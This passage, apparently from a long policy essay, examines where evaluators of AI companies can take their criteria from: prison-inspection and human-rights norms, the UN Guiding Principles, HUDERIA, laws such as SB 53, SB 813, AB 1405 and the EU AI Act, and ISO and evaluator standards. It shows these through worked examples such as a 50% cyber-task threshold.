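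The European Court addressed the difference in *Muršić v Croatia* (2016). If a prisoner in a shared cell has less than 3 square metres of floor space, the court strongly presumes a violation. The state can normally rebut this only if the shortfall was brief, occasional and minor and conditions were otherwise acceptable. The court found a violation for the 27 consecutive days Kristijan Muršić spent with less than 3 square metres, but not for his shorter, scattered periods with too little space. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture, which visits prisons across the Council of Europe's member states, asks for 4 square metres. The court declined to adopt the higher figure, and observed that preventive monitoring by its nature aims at "a degree of protection that is greater" than the court's own. Rebecca Minty and Andreea Lachsz, two prison inspectors from Canberra, quote this passage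 in the newsletter of the Expert Network on External Prison Oversight and Human Rights.

Suppose two men share a cell with 7 square metres of floor, not counting the toilet, so each has 3.5. The court would not presume a violation, although it might still find one if they were locked in nearly all day without fresh air. The committee, applying the same prohibition of inhuman and degrading treatment, would fault the cell for its size alone.

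*Muršić* explains why a preventive body may ask for more than a court, but not how much more, so it gives no reason to treat 4 square metres as right and 5 as excessive. The committee based its figure on experience of prisons and published it, so states can at least dispute it.

### Soft law, interpretation and money

Many of the norms behind the Expectations are soft law: states have agreed to them without making them legally binding. The Mandela Rules are a resolution of the UN General Assembly, and no prisoner can sue a government for breaking Rule 12. Naylor writes that "a right is only as good as any available remedy". Even the treaties may not help much. Australian authorities held a 16-year-old Aboriginal boy with a mild intellectual disability in isolation in harsh conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee found violations of a binding treaty, but the Australian government rejected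 the findings.

The difficulty of enforcing human-rights standards is a serious objection to relying on them to protect prisoners, but a weaker objection to using them as criteria. An inspector can correctly find that a prison treats people worse than states have agreed prisons should, even if nobody can enforce the standard. Courts also sometimes make non-binding rules binding. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in Ontario, following the Mandela Rules, held that more than 15 consecutive days in segregation was cruel and unusual punishment. Canada's parliament then replaced segregation in federal prisons with new units that were supposed to give prisoners at least four hours a day out of their cells. Even after the rule became law, someone still had to check whether prisons followed it. Howard Sapers, who chairs the panel that monitors the units, reported in the Expert Network on External Prison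 Oversight and Human Rights' newsletter that 45.5% of stays in 2022 lasted 32 days or longer, and that many prisoners did not get their four hours.

A governor might also object, correctly, that Taylor's staff, not the United Nations, decided what "adequate space" means. Human-rights standards narrow an inspector's discretion without removing it, and the inspectorate revises its own criteria. It began using the current edition for men's prisons in October 2023, the month inspectors arrived at Bedford. Three of Bedford's four grades fell to poor on that visit. The new wording is unlikely to be the reason, given the rats, mould and sewage in the prison, but it could be in a closer case. Operators have limited means of contesting a judgement. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Debriefing paper for the inspection of HMP Bedford* (2023) offers them the chance to correct factual inaccuracies before publication,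 but not to dispute the grade. The best protection is for evaluators to mark which words of a criterion come from the human-rights instrument and which are their own.

Money is also a constraint. Governors of prisons like Bedford have to take the people the courts send, and may have nowhere better to put a man who is acutely ill. The inspectorate's annual report for 2025–26 describes a patient at another prison, Swaleside, who waited 711 days for transfer to a secure hospital, according to The Justice Gap's *Prisoners locked up 22 hours a day as drugs spread through jails* (2026). When inspectors returned to Bedford in 2024 and found living conditions still not good enough for most prisoners, a Prison Service spokesperson pointed to the "overcrowding crisis engulfing our jails", according to BBC News' *Bedford Prison makes 'fragile' improvement progress*.

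Minty and Lachsz accept that inspectorates should adapt international standards to local conditions, but they distinguish this from departing from the standards because a government has not paid for enough staff. Naylor notes that European courts have similarly held that severe overcrowding can be inhuman and degrading even if nobody meant to humiliate the prisoners.

The inspectorate handles this by keeping its findings separate from blame. It promises to direct its criticism at the level of leadership with the most capacity to change the outcome. In its 2026 report on Bedford, HM Inspectorate of Prisons congratulated the governor and her staff on their progress but still graded purposeful activity as poor, and it told regional and national leaders to fill the senior posts about to become vacant. Prisoners still live in cramped cells even when a lack of money excuses the governor. The same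 separation would help when evaluating a small AI company that cannot afford good security. The evaluator can acknowledge that the company did what it could and still report that a thief could steal its model.

### The Guiding Principles as criteria for companies

Human-rights treaties bind states, so an evaluator cannot hold a company to them directly. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, connect human-rights standards to companies. Under the Principles, which are soft law, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government does. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities, and should try to prevent harm that its products cause through the businesses it deals with.

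To meet this responsibility, a company carries out what the Principles call human rights due diligence. It assesses how its activities affect people's rights, acts on the results, tracks whether the action worked and reports on it. Several of these requirements are specific enough to use as criteria with little change. Under Principle 18, for example, the assessment should involve meaningful consultation with the people who may be affected. An evaluator can ask an AI company to list the people it consulted before releasing a model and the changes it made as a result.

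Complaints procedures get the most detailed treatment, with eight criteria in Principle 31. Predictability, for instance, requires a known procedure with an indicative time for each stage. Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice about dieting and her parents write to the company. If the only channel is an email address with no stated procedure or timetable, the company does not meet this criterion, and two evaluators would very likely agree on that.

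The Principles also set an order of priority. A company that cannot deal with every problem at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right, not by its cost to the company. A safety framework that covered the theft of a valuable model but ignored harm to vulnerable users would look unbalanced by this standard, even if the company had kept every promise in it.

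### HUDERIA

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, a more specialised method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA supports the Council's AI treaty, which opened for signature the same year, but is not itself binding.

An assessor first analyses what the system is for, how it works, who will use it and on whom, and then consults the people it may affect. Next, the assessor rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and draws up a plan to reduce the harms and give redress to those who suffer them. The assessor repeats the process when the system or its surroundings change.

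Suppose a city wants to use AI to flag possible benefit fraud. The context analysis would show that a false alarm could leave a family without money for food. Interviews with claimants might show that people with irregular working hours get flagged more often. These findings are enough to write a criterion, for example that no payment stops until a staff member has checked the case and heard from the claimant.

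HUDERIA, however, is a procedure for arriving at criteria and does not itself contain that criterion. Two assessors could follow it faithfully and set different limits. It also works best for a system with a known purpose. A frontier model has millions of users, who use it for tasks as different as homework and hacking, so its developer cannot describe the context as the city can.

### A Global Network Initiative assessment

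The Global Network Initiative was testing technology companies against rights-based criteria before HUDERIA existed. Companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors founded it in 2008 to deal with government demands for censorship and for users' data. Its members commit to principles on freedom of expression and privacy, with guidelines on how to implement them. For example, when a government asks for a user's data, the company should seek a written demand that explains the legal basis and identifies the official responsible, and should interpret the demand narrowly. An evaluator could apply this criterion unchanged to an AI company that receives a police request for somebody's chatbot conversations.

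Independent assessors check the company's procedures and a selection of real cases. The Initiative's board, which includes companies as well as the other groups, then decides the outcome.

In January 2014, the Initiative published the results of its first full assessments, which covered Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. The board found all three compliant. By then Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had revealed how much user data American intelligence agencies were obtaining from technology companies. Secrecy laws prevented the companies from showing the assessors how they handled the agencies' demands for data, so the verdict did not cover what most worried users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group and founding member, had resigned in October 2013 because the companies could not share this information with their fellow members.

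The threshold for passing was also a problem. The board asks whether a company is making good-faith efforts to implement the principles, with improvement over time. In the assessments of 2018 and 2019, it found that all eleven companies it considered were doing so. A verdict that every company receives does not help a customer choose between them, even if all eleven deserved it. The guideline on written demands is precise, but a company could presumably ignore it in some cases, improve a little in the next cycle, and remain in good standing.

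### Where rights norms are specific and where they run out

Human-rights norms guide an evaluator best in areas where courts and expert bodies have applied them for decades, such as discrimination. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, language and religion, so an evaluator knows which groups to compare. If a recruitment system shortlists 30 of every 100 qualified men and 20 of every 100 equally qualified women, the evaluator can demand a justification from the company. But the treaty does not specify which measure of equal treatment to use. A bank's lending model can approve two groups at the same rate, or it can approve the same share of those in each group who would have repaid. If the groups repay at different rates, the model usually cannot do both.

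Interference with privacy must likewise be lawful, necessary and proportionate, much the same conditions that the prison inspectorate applies to restrictions on prisoners. Suppose an AI company stores every conversation for five years to detect misuse. The evaluator can ask whether 30 days would achieve nearly as much, and if the company has never checked, it has not shown that five years is necessary.

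Human-rights standards are much harder to apply to catastrophic risk. The right to life plainly applies to an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic, and the Guiding Principles would give such a harm top priority because it is grave, widespread and irreversible. But they do not set an acceptable probability for it. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths, and another will almost certainly contribute to a hundred. The expected number of deaths is about the same. No human-rights instrument settles whether a company may release either model, or whether the two cases should be treated as equal.

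Some lawyers think this sort of argument gives up on rights too early. Nathalie Smuha, in *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2020), rejects the criticisms that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow or too abstract to govern AI. She answers the criticism about abstraction partly by saying that legislators should make the rights more concrete where necessary. This is a good defence of human rights as a basis for law, but it relies on somebody else to write the detail.

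Case law offers them better support. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held the state responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Experts had warned of the danger two years earlier, so the right to life covers technical hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. In 2024, in a climate change case brought by a group of older Swiss women, the court found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, in part because it had not quantified a national limit on its greenhouse gas emissions. The court left the choice of limit largely to the state, within a general aim of reaching net zero in about three decades, and relied on climate science for its understanding of the danger.

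By analogy, an evaluator could use human-rights standards to fault an AI company that has no threshold for catastrophic risk, or that cannot explain how it chose its threshold and whom it consulted. In the earlier cyber case, the evaluator could legitimately criticize the 50% line this way, but would need another source to say that the line should be 30%.

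## Taking criteria from the law

A legislature could settle the argument about the 30% line by writing 30% into a statute. The company could then no longer move the line, and crossing it without safeguards would be unlawful whatever the company had promised. Hardly any AI law passed by late 2026 works like this. A few give evaluators something to measure, several require companies to follow rules they wrote themselves, and the newest regulate the evaluators.

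| Law | What it gives an evaluator | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A calculation to run on hiring software | Nobody, because the law has no pass mark |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A legal duty on AI companies to publish a safety framework and keep to it | The company |
| The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A duty to reduce severe risks and to justify the level of risk accepted | The company at first, though regulators can disagree |
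| The EU Digital Services Act | Broad duties on very large online platforms, with a yearly audit | The auditor, often starting from the platform's own benchmarks |
| California's SB 813 | State designation for expert evaluators | The evaluator, who proposes the metrics |
| California's AB 1405 | Rules on how auditors behave and what they report | Industry standards, where they exist |

### A calculation without a pass mark

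Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens job applicants in New York City. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results online. The department's rules prescribe the test.

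The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men. The selection rates are 0.20 and 0.30, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores rather than a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

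Any two competent auditors with the same data will report 0.67, so the criterion is very reliable. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.10, and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. An auditor who wants a threshold has to take one from elsewhere, most obviously from a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, under which a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.80, the tool would have had to select 48 women instead of 40.

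The ratio also doesn't depend on how many people applied. If the tool selected 4 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men, the ratio would again be 0.67. With groups this small, a tool that treated everyone alike would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. With 200 people in each group, it would do so only about one time in 40. An evaluator who borrows the four-fifths threshold therefore also needs a rule for small groups.

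Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tool. The researchers could not determine how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to its use of the tool. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a human's conclusion.

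The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Although auditors can agree on the impact ratio to two decimal places, the two public bodies differed widely on who was complying with the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the law as an example of poor design, apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. Anyone who writes such a criterion should spend as much effort on defining when it applies as on the formula.

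### SB 53 and the company's own framework

California's main law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before. An Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The framework must describe how the company approaches several topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its cybersecurity and its use of outside assessors. The law does not set these thresholds itself. Its most useful wording for an evaluator is in the basic duty. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

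The words "comply with" make it unlawful for a company to break its promise. If a model in the cyber case solved 55% of the tasks, above the company's 50% line, and the company released it without the promised safeguards, an evaluator could report a likely breach of SB 53. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for such a breach. The law changes nothing for the model that solved 45%.

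The company can also still change the threshold. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore raise the threshold from 50% to 60%, release the 55% model the next day, and explain the change three weeks later. It might struggle to justify the change convincingly, but the clause does not require it to. An evaluator working under SB 53 therefore has as much reason to specify in advance which version of the framework applies as one working under a private contract.

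Parts of the law apply regardless of what a company has promised. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an evaluator can compare a company's public account of a model with its internal test results. It also defines catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the term means a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. An evaluator can use this definition to check whether a framework is complete. A framework that dealt thoroughly with biological weapons but ignored attacks on banks would clearly be incomplete. But the definition covers only the size of the harm. Like the human-rights standards, the law does not specify how small the chance of such an event has to be.

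### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a criterion of its own. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments, which dropped the prohibition and brought the text much closer to California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and makes the company's framework legally binding, much as SB 53 does.

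"Unreasonable risk" would have been a poor criterion by the IAASB's standard of reliability, since two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model posed such a risk. But it would have let evaluators ask whether a release was safe enough without relying on the company's answer. Courts have defined words like "unreasonable" case by case in other fields, and companies would have had to consider how a judge might see their thresholds. Under the amended act, an evaluator who doubts the threshold itself has to find support for that doubt elsewhere.

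Illinois's SB 315 emphasizes checking, with annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits make it much more likely that someone will notice a broken promise, and companies cannot choose which year they are audited. How demanding an audit is depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the company's own framework, the auditor will find the same 50% threshold every year and have no basis in the framework for objecting to it.

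### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. The act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides the details. A company may sign the Code or show in another way that it complies with the act.

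A company that signs must divide each systemic risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then states which tiers it considers acceptable and why, and allows a safety margin in case its measurements are wrong or its safeguards fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable by these criteria.

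The company therefore still sets the threshold, as in California, but has to defend it. In the cyber case, the evaluator could ask for the reasoning behind 50%, which SB 53 requires the company to give only if it changes the figure. The evaluator could also fault the company for leaving too little margin, even without knowing the right threshold. A score of 45% is only weak evidence that the model is below the threshold, so a company that treated the model as safe on that score would have left almost no margin.

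Companies that sign the Code must also have independent outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. Both exceptions are reasonable, since good evaluators are scarce and repeating every test for a minor update would waste their time. But the company itself first judges whether an exception applies, so the claim that a new model is "similarly safe" is one of the first things an evaluator should check.

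Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Officials who think a company's tiers are too lenient can therefore act on that view, which nobody in California can do under SB 53. Whether this makes the tiers stricter will depend on how often the office uses the power and what standard it applies.

### Auditing broad duties on platforms

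Europe has more experience with audits of online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, for instance to children or elections, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one.

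To test whether a measure is "effective", an auditor has to decide what effect to look for. Rules the Commission adopted in 2023 require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor does not have to accept these benchmarks, but in the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors often used the platforms' own definitions of terms that the law leaves open.

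An auditor can turn a legal duty back into a company target by accepting the company's definition of the duty without question. For example, the law requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner. Suppose a platform defines "timely" as replying to 90% of reports within 72 hours (the figures are invented). An auditor samples 1,000 reports, finds that 930 got a reply in time, and gives a positive opinion. But 72 hours would be far too long for a woman whose former partner has posted her address, and the law gives the auditor good reason to ask whether reports like hers should have a shorter limit.

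In the same first round, some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was then investigating. Article 37 allows this if the auditor explains why. An auditor might well hesitate to judge a question that a regulator is about to decide, without access to the regulator's evidence. But the Commission opens investigations where it suspects a breach, so readers got no conclusion on some of the duties they had most reason to ask about. Secrecy laws left similar gaps in the Global Network Initiative's first assessments.

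Because the Digital Services Act requires the audit, an auditor can't easily decline the job for lack of suitable criteria. The auditor has to produce workable criteria within a few months or report that there were none. A legislature that requires audits before anyone has written the criteria should expect many reports to rely on the company's own figures.

### Evaluators who bring their own criteria

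In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. One of them, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until January 2028 to decide how to select them. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that an executive order brought the deadline for publishing the selection criteria forward to 1 May 2027.

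An organisation seeking the designation must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes. The agency then considers whether the organisation can assess risks, has staff with enough technical skill and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law therefore sets criteria for evaluators and leaves them to set the criteria for AI systems. Two qualified verifiers could judge the same model quite differently. In the cyber case, one might pass the model because it solved fewer than half of the tasks, while the other might pass it only if skilled attackers failed to get past its safeguards for a month.

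This has advantages while nobody knows which tests are best. Verifiers can drop a test that no longer suits current models without waiting for the legislature, and the agency can compare several approaches. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Over time, these groups could replace the verifiers' various metrics with common ones.

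But the company chooses and pays the verifier. SB 813 guards against bribery by barring any payment that depends on the result, but a company can still choose the verifier with the easiest test. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool.

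Outsiders may also find it hard to compare the tests. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual report with summaries of its standards and methods, but may redact details to protect trade secrets or security. Some secrecy is sensible, because a company that knew the hacking tasks in advance could train its model on them. The verifier could disclose the pass mark and the reasons for it without revealing the tasks.

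The enacted text of SB 813 rules out any requirement for companies to hire a verifier, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the law as "a voluntary flexible framework".

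### What the legislature took out of SB 813

Earlier drafts would have given private criteria much more legal force. In the first version collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models as safe, and a developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court if the model injured someone. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

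This change matters for the quality of criteria because a court can now ask whether the certifier's test was any good. Under the first draft, a lenient test would have protected a certifier's clients from claims by the people they harmed, so companies would have had good reason to look for the most lenient certifier. If a chatbot now told a burglar how to disable a family's alarm, the developer could show the judge its audit report, and the family's lawyer could point out that the auditor had never tested for this.

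The legislature also changed what an audit is for. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis describes an audit as a check of an AI system against either state law or an "advanced safety standard". A later draft defined it as a check on whether a system meets the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements needed to comply with state law. In the enacted version, the auditor assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law.

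An auditor might find that a company reviewed its test results before every release, with the right people present and full minutes, and report that its controls work. The model could still help a novice break into a water company. Under the earlier wording, the auditor would also have had to examine the model. The loss is smaller than it seems because state law set almost no minimum safety requirements for frontier models, so the auditor would have had little to check the model against. Verifiers can also still assess a model's risks directly if a client asks them to.

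### AB 1405 and the route back to 50%

The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells audits of this kind to register with the state from January 2029. According to CalMatters, auditors may not audit their own work or discuss a job with the company during the audit. They also may not audit a matter they had a major part in as the company's employee within the past 12 months. They must keep the evidence for ten years.

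The rules on the report are even more useful for writing criteria. The auditor must explain the basis of each result, suggest ways to fix each deficiency where appropriate, and describe whether the company followed its own safety standards. The report must also list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access or evidence. An auditor who got four days for a job that needed twenty would probably have to record the work left undone. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, so the public may never read that list.

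AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" to the extent that suitable ones exist. These standards govern how auditors carry out the audit. Auditors must look to state law for what the company has to achieve, because the audit covers the controls the company needs to comply with that law.

In the cyber case, the state law that applies to frontier models is SB 53, which refers the auditor back to the company's own 50% threshold. Even a registered, independent and highly skilled auditor would have to report that the company complied. Better rules about auditors make this finding more trustworthy, but it still shows only that the company met a threshold it set for itself.

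### The proposal for state standards

Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked a group of experts whether state law should go further. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one idea was for verifiers to check companies' frameworks and risk assessments "pursuant to standards deemed adequate" by a verifier. This would have moved the choice of standard from the company to the verifier, who would often be the company's contractor.

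Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) describes another idea, which was to have independent third parties write the companies' safety plans. A third party could set a threshold without worrying about the release date. Someone else would have to do the audit, because AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work. The plan's writer would also need to know a great deal about the company's models, and would learn most of it from the company.

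California's Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations with the state's emergency office and outside experts, and they were published in November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the governor's summary, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state and "not companies themselves" should set baseline standards that every AI company must follow. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would turn these standards into testing procedures, assess models throughout their development, and give regulators their unredacted findings.

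The proposal defines an adequate audit mainly by dividing the work between the state and verifiers. In the cyber case, the state might require that a novice cannot use a released model to break into a small business's network. Verifiers would then choose the tasks, recruit the novices and decide how many attempts to allow. If the company's framework permitted the release because the model had scored 45%, the auditor could still fail it. This would be the first adequacy verdict in California backed by law.

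Verifiers would still have a lot of discretion. One might give its novices an hour and another two weeks, and a model could easily pass the first test and fail the second. To apply the standard consistently, the state would have to approve the verifiers' procedures or compare their results. Another recommendation, requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, needs less interpretation. An evaluator can ask for a drill and time it, although the state would still have to set the time limit.

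CalMatters reports that the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that was not independent or skilled enough. It also reports the experts' suggestion that the state consider assigning auditors itself, instead of letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories because they want to keep getting the work. If officials assigned the work, an auditor could fail a model without fear of losing the next contract. The officials would need some technical understanding to match auditors with the right jobs.

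None of this is binding until the legislature acts. The recommendations also cover only catastrophic risk, leaving out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. According to the recommendations, a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. That is plausible, but the criteria would be less useful for those harms than the auditors, since a test of whether novices can break into a network doesn't help judge how a chatbot talks to a depressed teenager.

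One objection to legal criteria in general is that they can diverge from international standards. BSA, a trade group for software companies, warned that SB 813 could have this effect in California. If a company had to pass slightly different tests in Sacramento and Brussels, the extra paperwork would use up money it could have spent on safety. SB 813 already requires the agency to align its procedures with existing audit standards where practicable, and the experts propose that the state's safety standards refer to national and international ones.

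Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised the other objection, that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind AB 1405, worries more about companies that test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. The harm from minimal compliance depends on what the law requires. A company can comply with Local Law 144 by publishing a number and changing nothing, but even minimal compliance with a rule about novices and small businesses would mean building safeguards that keep the novices out.

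## Taking criteria from technical and professional standards

AB 1405 refers auditors to industry standards for carrying out an audit. Other standards cover how a company manages its work and how developers should build a test. As of late 2026, no recognised standard defines how safe a frontier model has to be before release. People easily confuse these standards, because a company can truthfully announce that it meets an international standard even if nobody outside the company has examined its model.

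### What a management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. One clause requires the organisation to assess AI risks at planned intervals and whenever it proposes a significant change, and to keep records of the results.

In the earlier cyber case, an auditor would ask for the assessment of the new model. If the assessment is on file, was done on schedule and follows the company's own method, the company conforms to the clause. This holds even if the file records that the model solved 45 of 100 hacking tasks and that managers accepted the risk. The auditor can't object under the clause, because ISO/IEC 42001 has the company set its own risk criteria.

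Certificates can also become outdated, because a frontier company can release several models between audits. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

ISO 31000 is looser still, offering general guidance on managing any kind of risk. ISO does not intend it for certification, so an auditor can use it to criticise a company's reasoning but not to certify the company.

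### Standards for products and tests

The European standard for household smoke alarms requires an alarm to reach at least 85 decibels at 3 metres. An inspector with a sound meter can fail a quiet alarm even if the factory that made it has a management certificate. The certificate shows that the factory works as its managers planned, but their plan may allow alarms that are quieter than the standard requires.

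Frontier AI has no numerical limit comparable to the 85-decibel threshold for workplace noise. The closest standards cover how tests are built. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, a government technical standard for people who build evaluations, requires evidence that a human or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of the test. With that evidence, an auditor could rule out the possibility that a model scored low only because the whole test was broken.

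Faults in individual tasks are harder to catch. Suppose ten of the 100 tasks in the cyber case were impossible because of a missing file. The model would then have solved 45 of the 90 working tasks, exactly the company's 50% threshold. One working sample would not reveal the missing file. The standard also requires developers to run the evaluation on a frontier model and read the logs for faults, which probably would reveal it. Even if the test had no faults, it would not establish whether 50% is the right threshold.

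### Standards for the evaluator

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on a general standard for certifiers, under which staff who have advised a client on its management system must normally wait at least two years before auditing that client. If the lead auditor had designed the client's risk process the year before, whoever checks the certifier could conclude that the audit was not impartial, even if the risk process was excellent.

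AEF-1 applies to evaluations of AI rather than to certificates. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for access, resources, independence and transparency. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators need at least open-ended querying of the model, and ideally access to its internal workings as well. They should also have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and should control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

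If a company lets an evaluator run only company-approved prompts, an auditor could conclude that the evaluation fell short of AEF-1, and a reader should then give little weight to a reassuring result. But open-ended access does not guarantee that the evaluator asked good questions, and a well-run evaluation can show that a model is dangerous.

### Where the standards stood in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum observed in its account of third-party assessment that frontier capability evaluations lacked technical standards, so assessors designed their studies differently and the results were hard to compare. Several bodies have been working on this problem, mostly on parts of it that don't involve setting a safety threshold.

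In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, develops AI standards. Its first standard in support of the EU AI Act, EN 18286, came out in summer 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Developers of frontier models are therefore not its main audience. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 under development, including one on AI risk management.

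Such a standard gets its main legal effect from being listed in the EU's Official Journal, not from publication alone. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the text accurately reflects the AI Act and, if it does, lists the standard. A company that follows the listed standard is then presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

In 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, began a "zero draft" of a standard for testing and evaluating AI. In its outline, NIST planned to pass the draft to a private-sector-led committee, which could propose it to ISO and IEC. NIST does not expect to maintain it after that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has a separate mandate to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. Guidance on automated evaluations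 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies, links to another NIST draft, AI 800-2.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI staff, works on standards for audits. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier audits defines four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that could withstand deception, so that a reader could tell a week-long audit from a year-long one. AVERI does not plan to perform audits itself, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, so it would not earn fees from an easy standard. But as the article points out, someone still has to decide who will do the audits and on what basis.

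In biology, a working group at NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is trying to make evaluation results comparable. Its premise is that a result describes a particular system tested under a particular procedure. If one laboratory tests a model with web search and another tests the same model without it, their scores may differ.

### Safety frameworks beside risk-management standards

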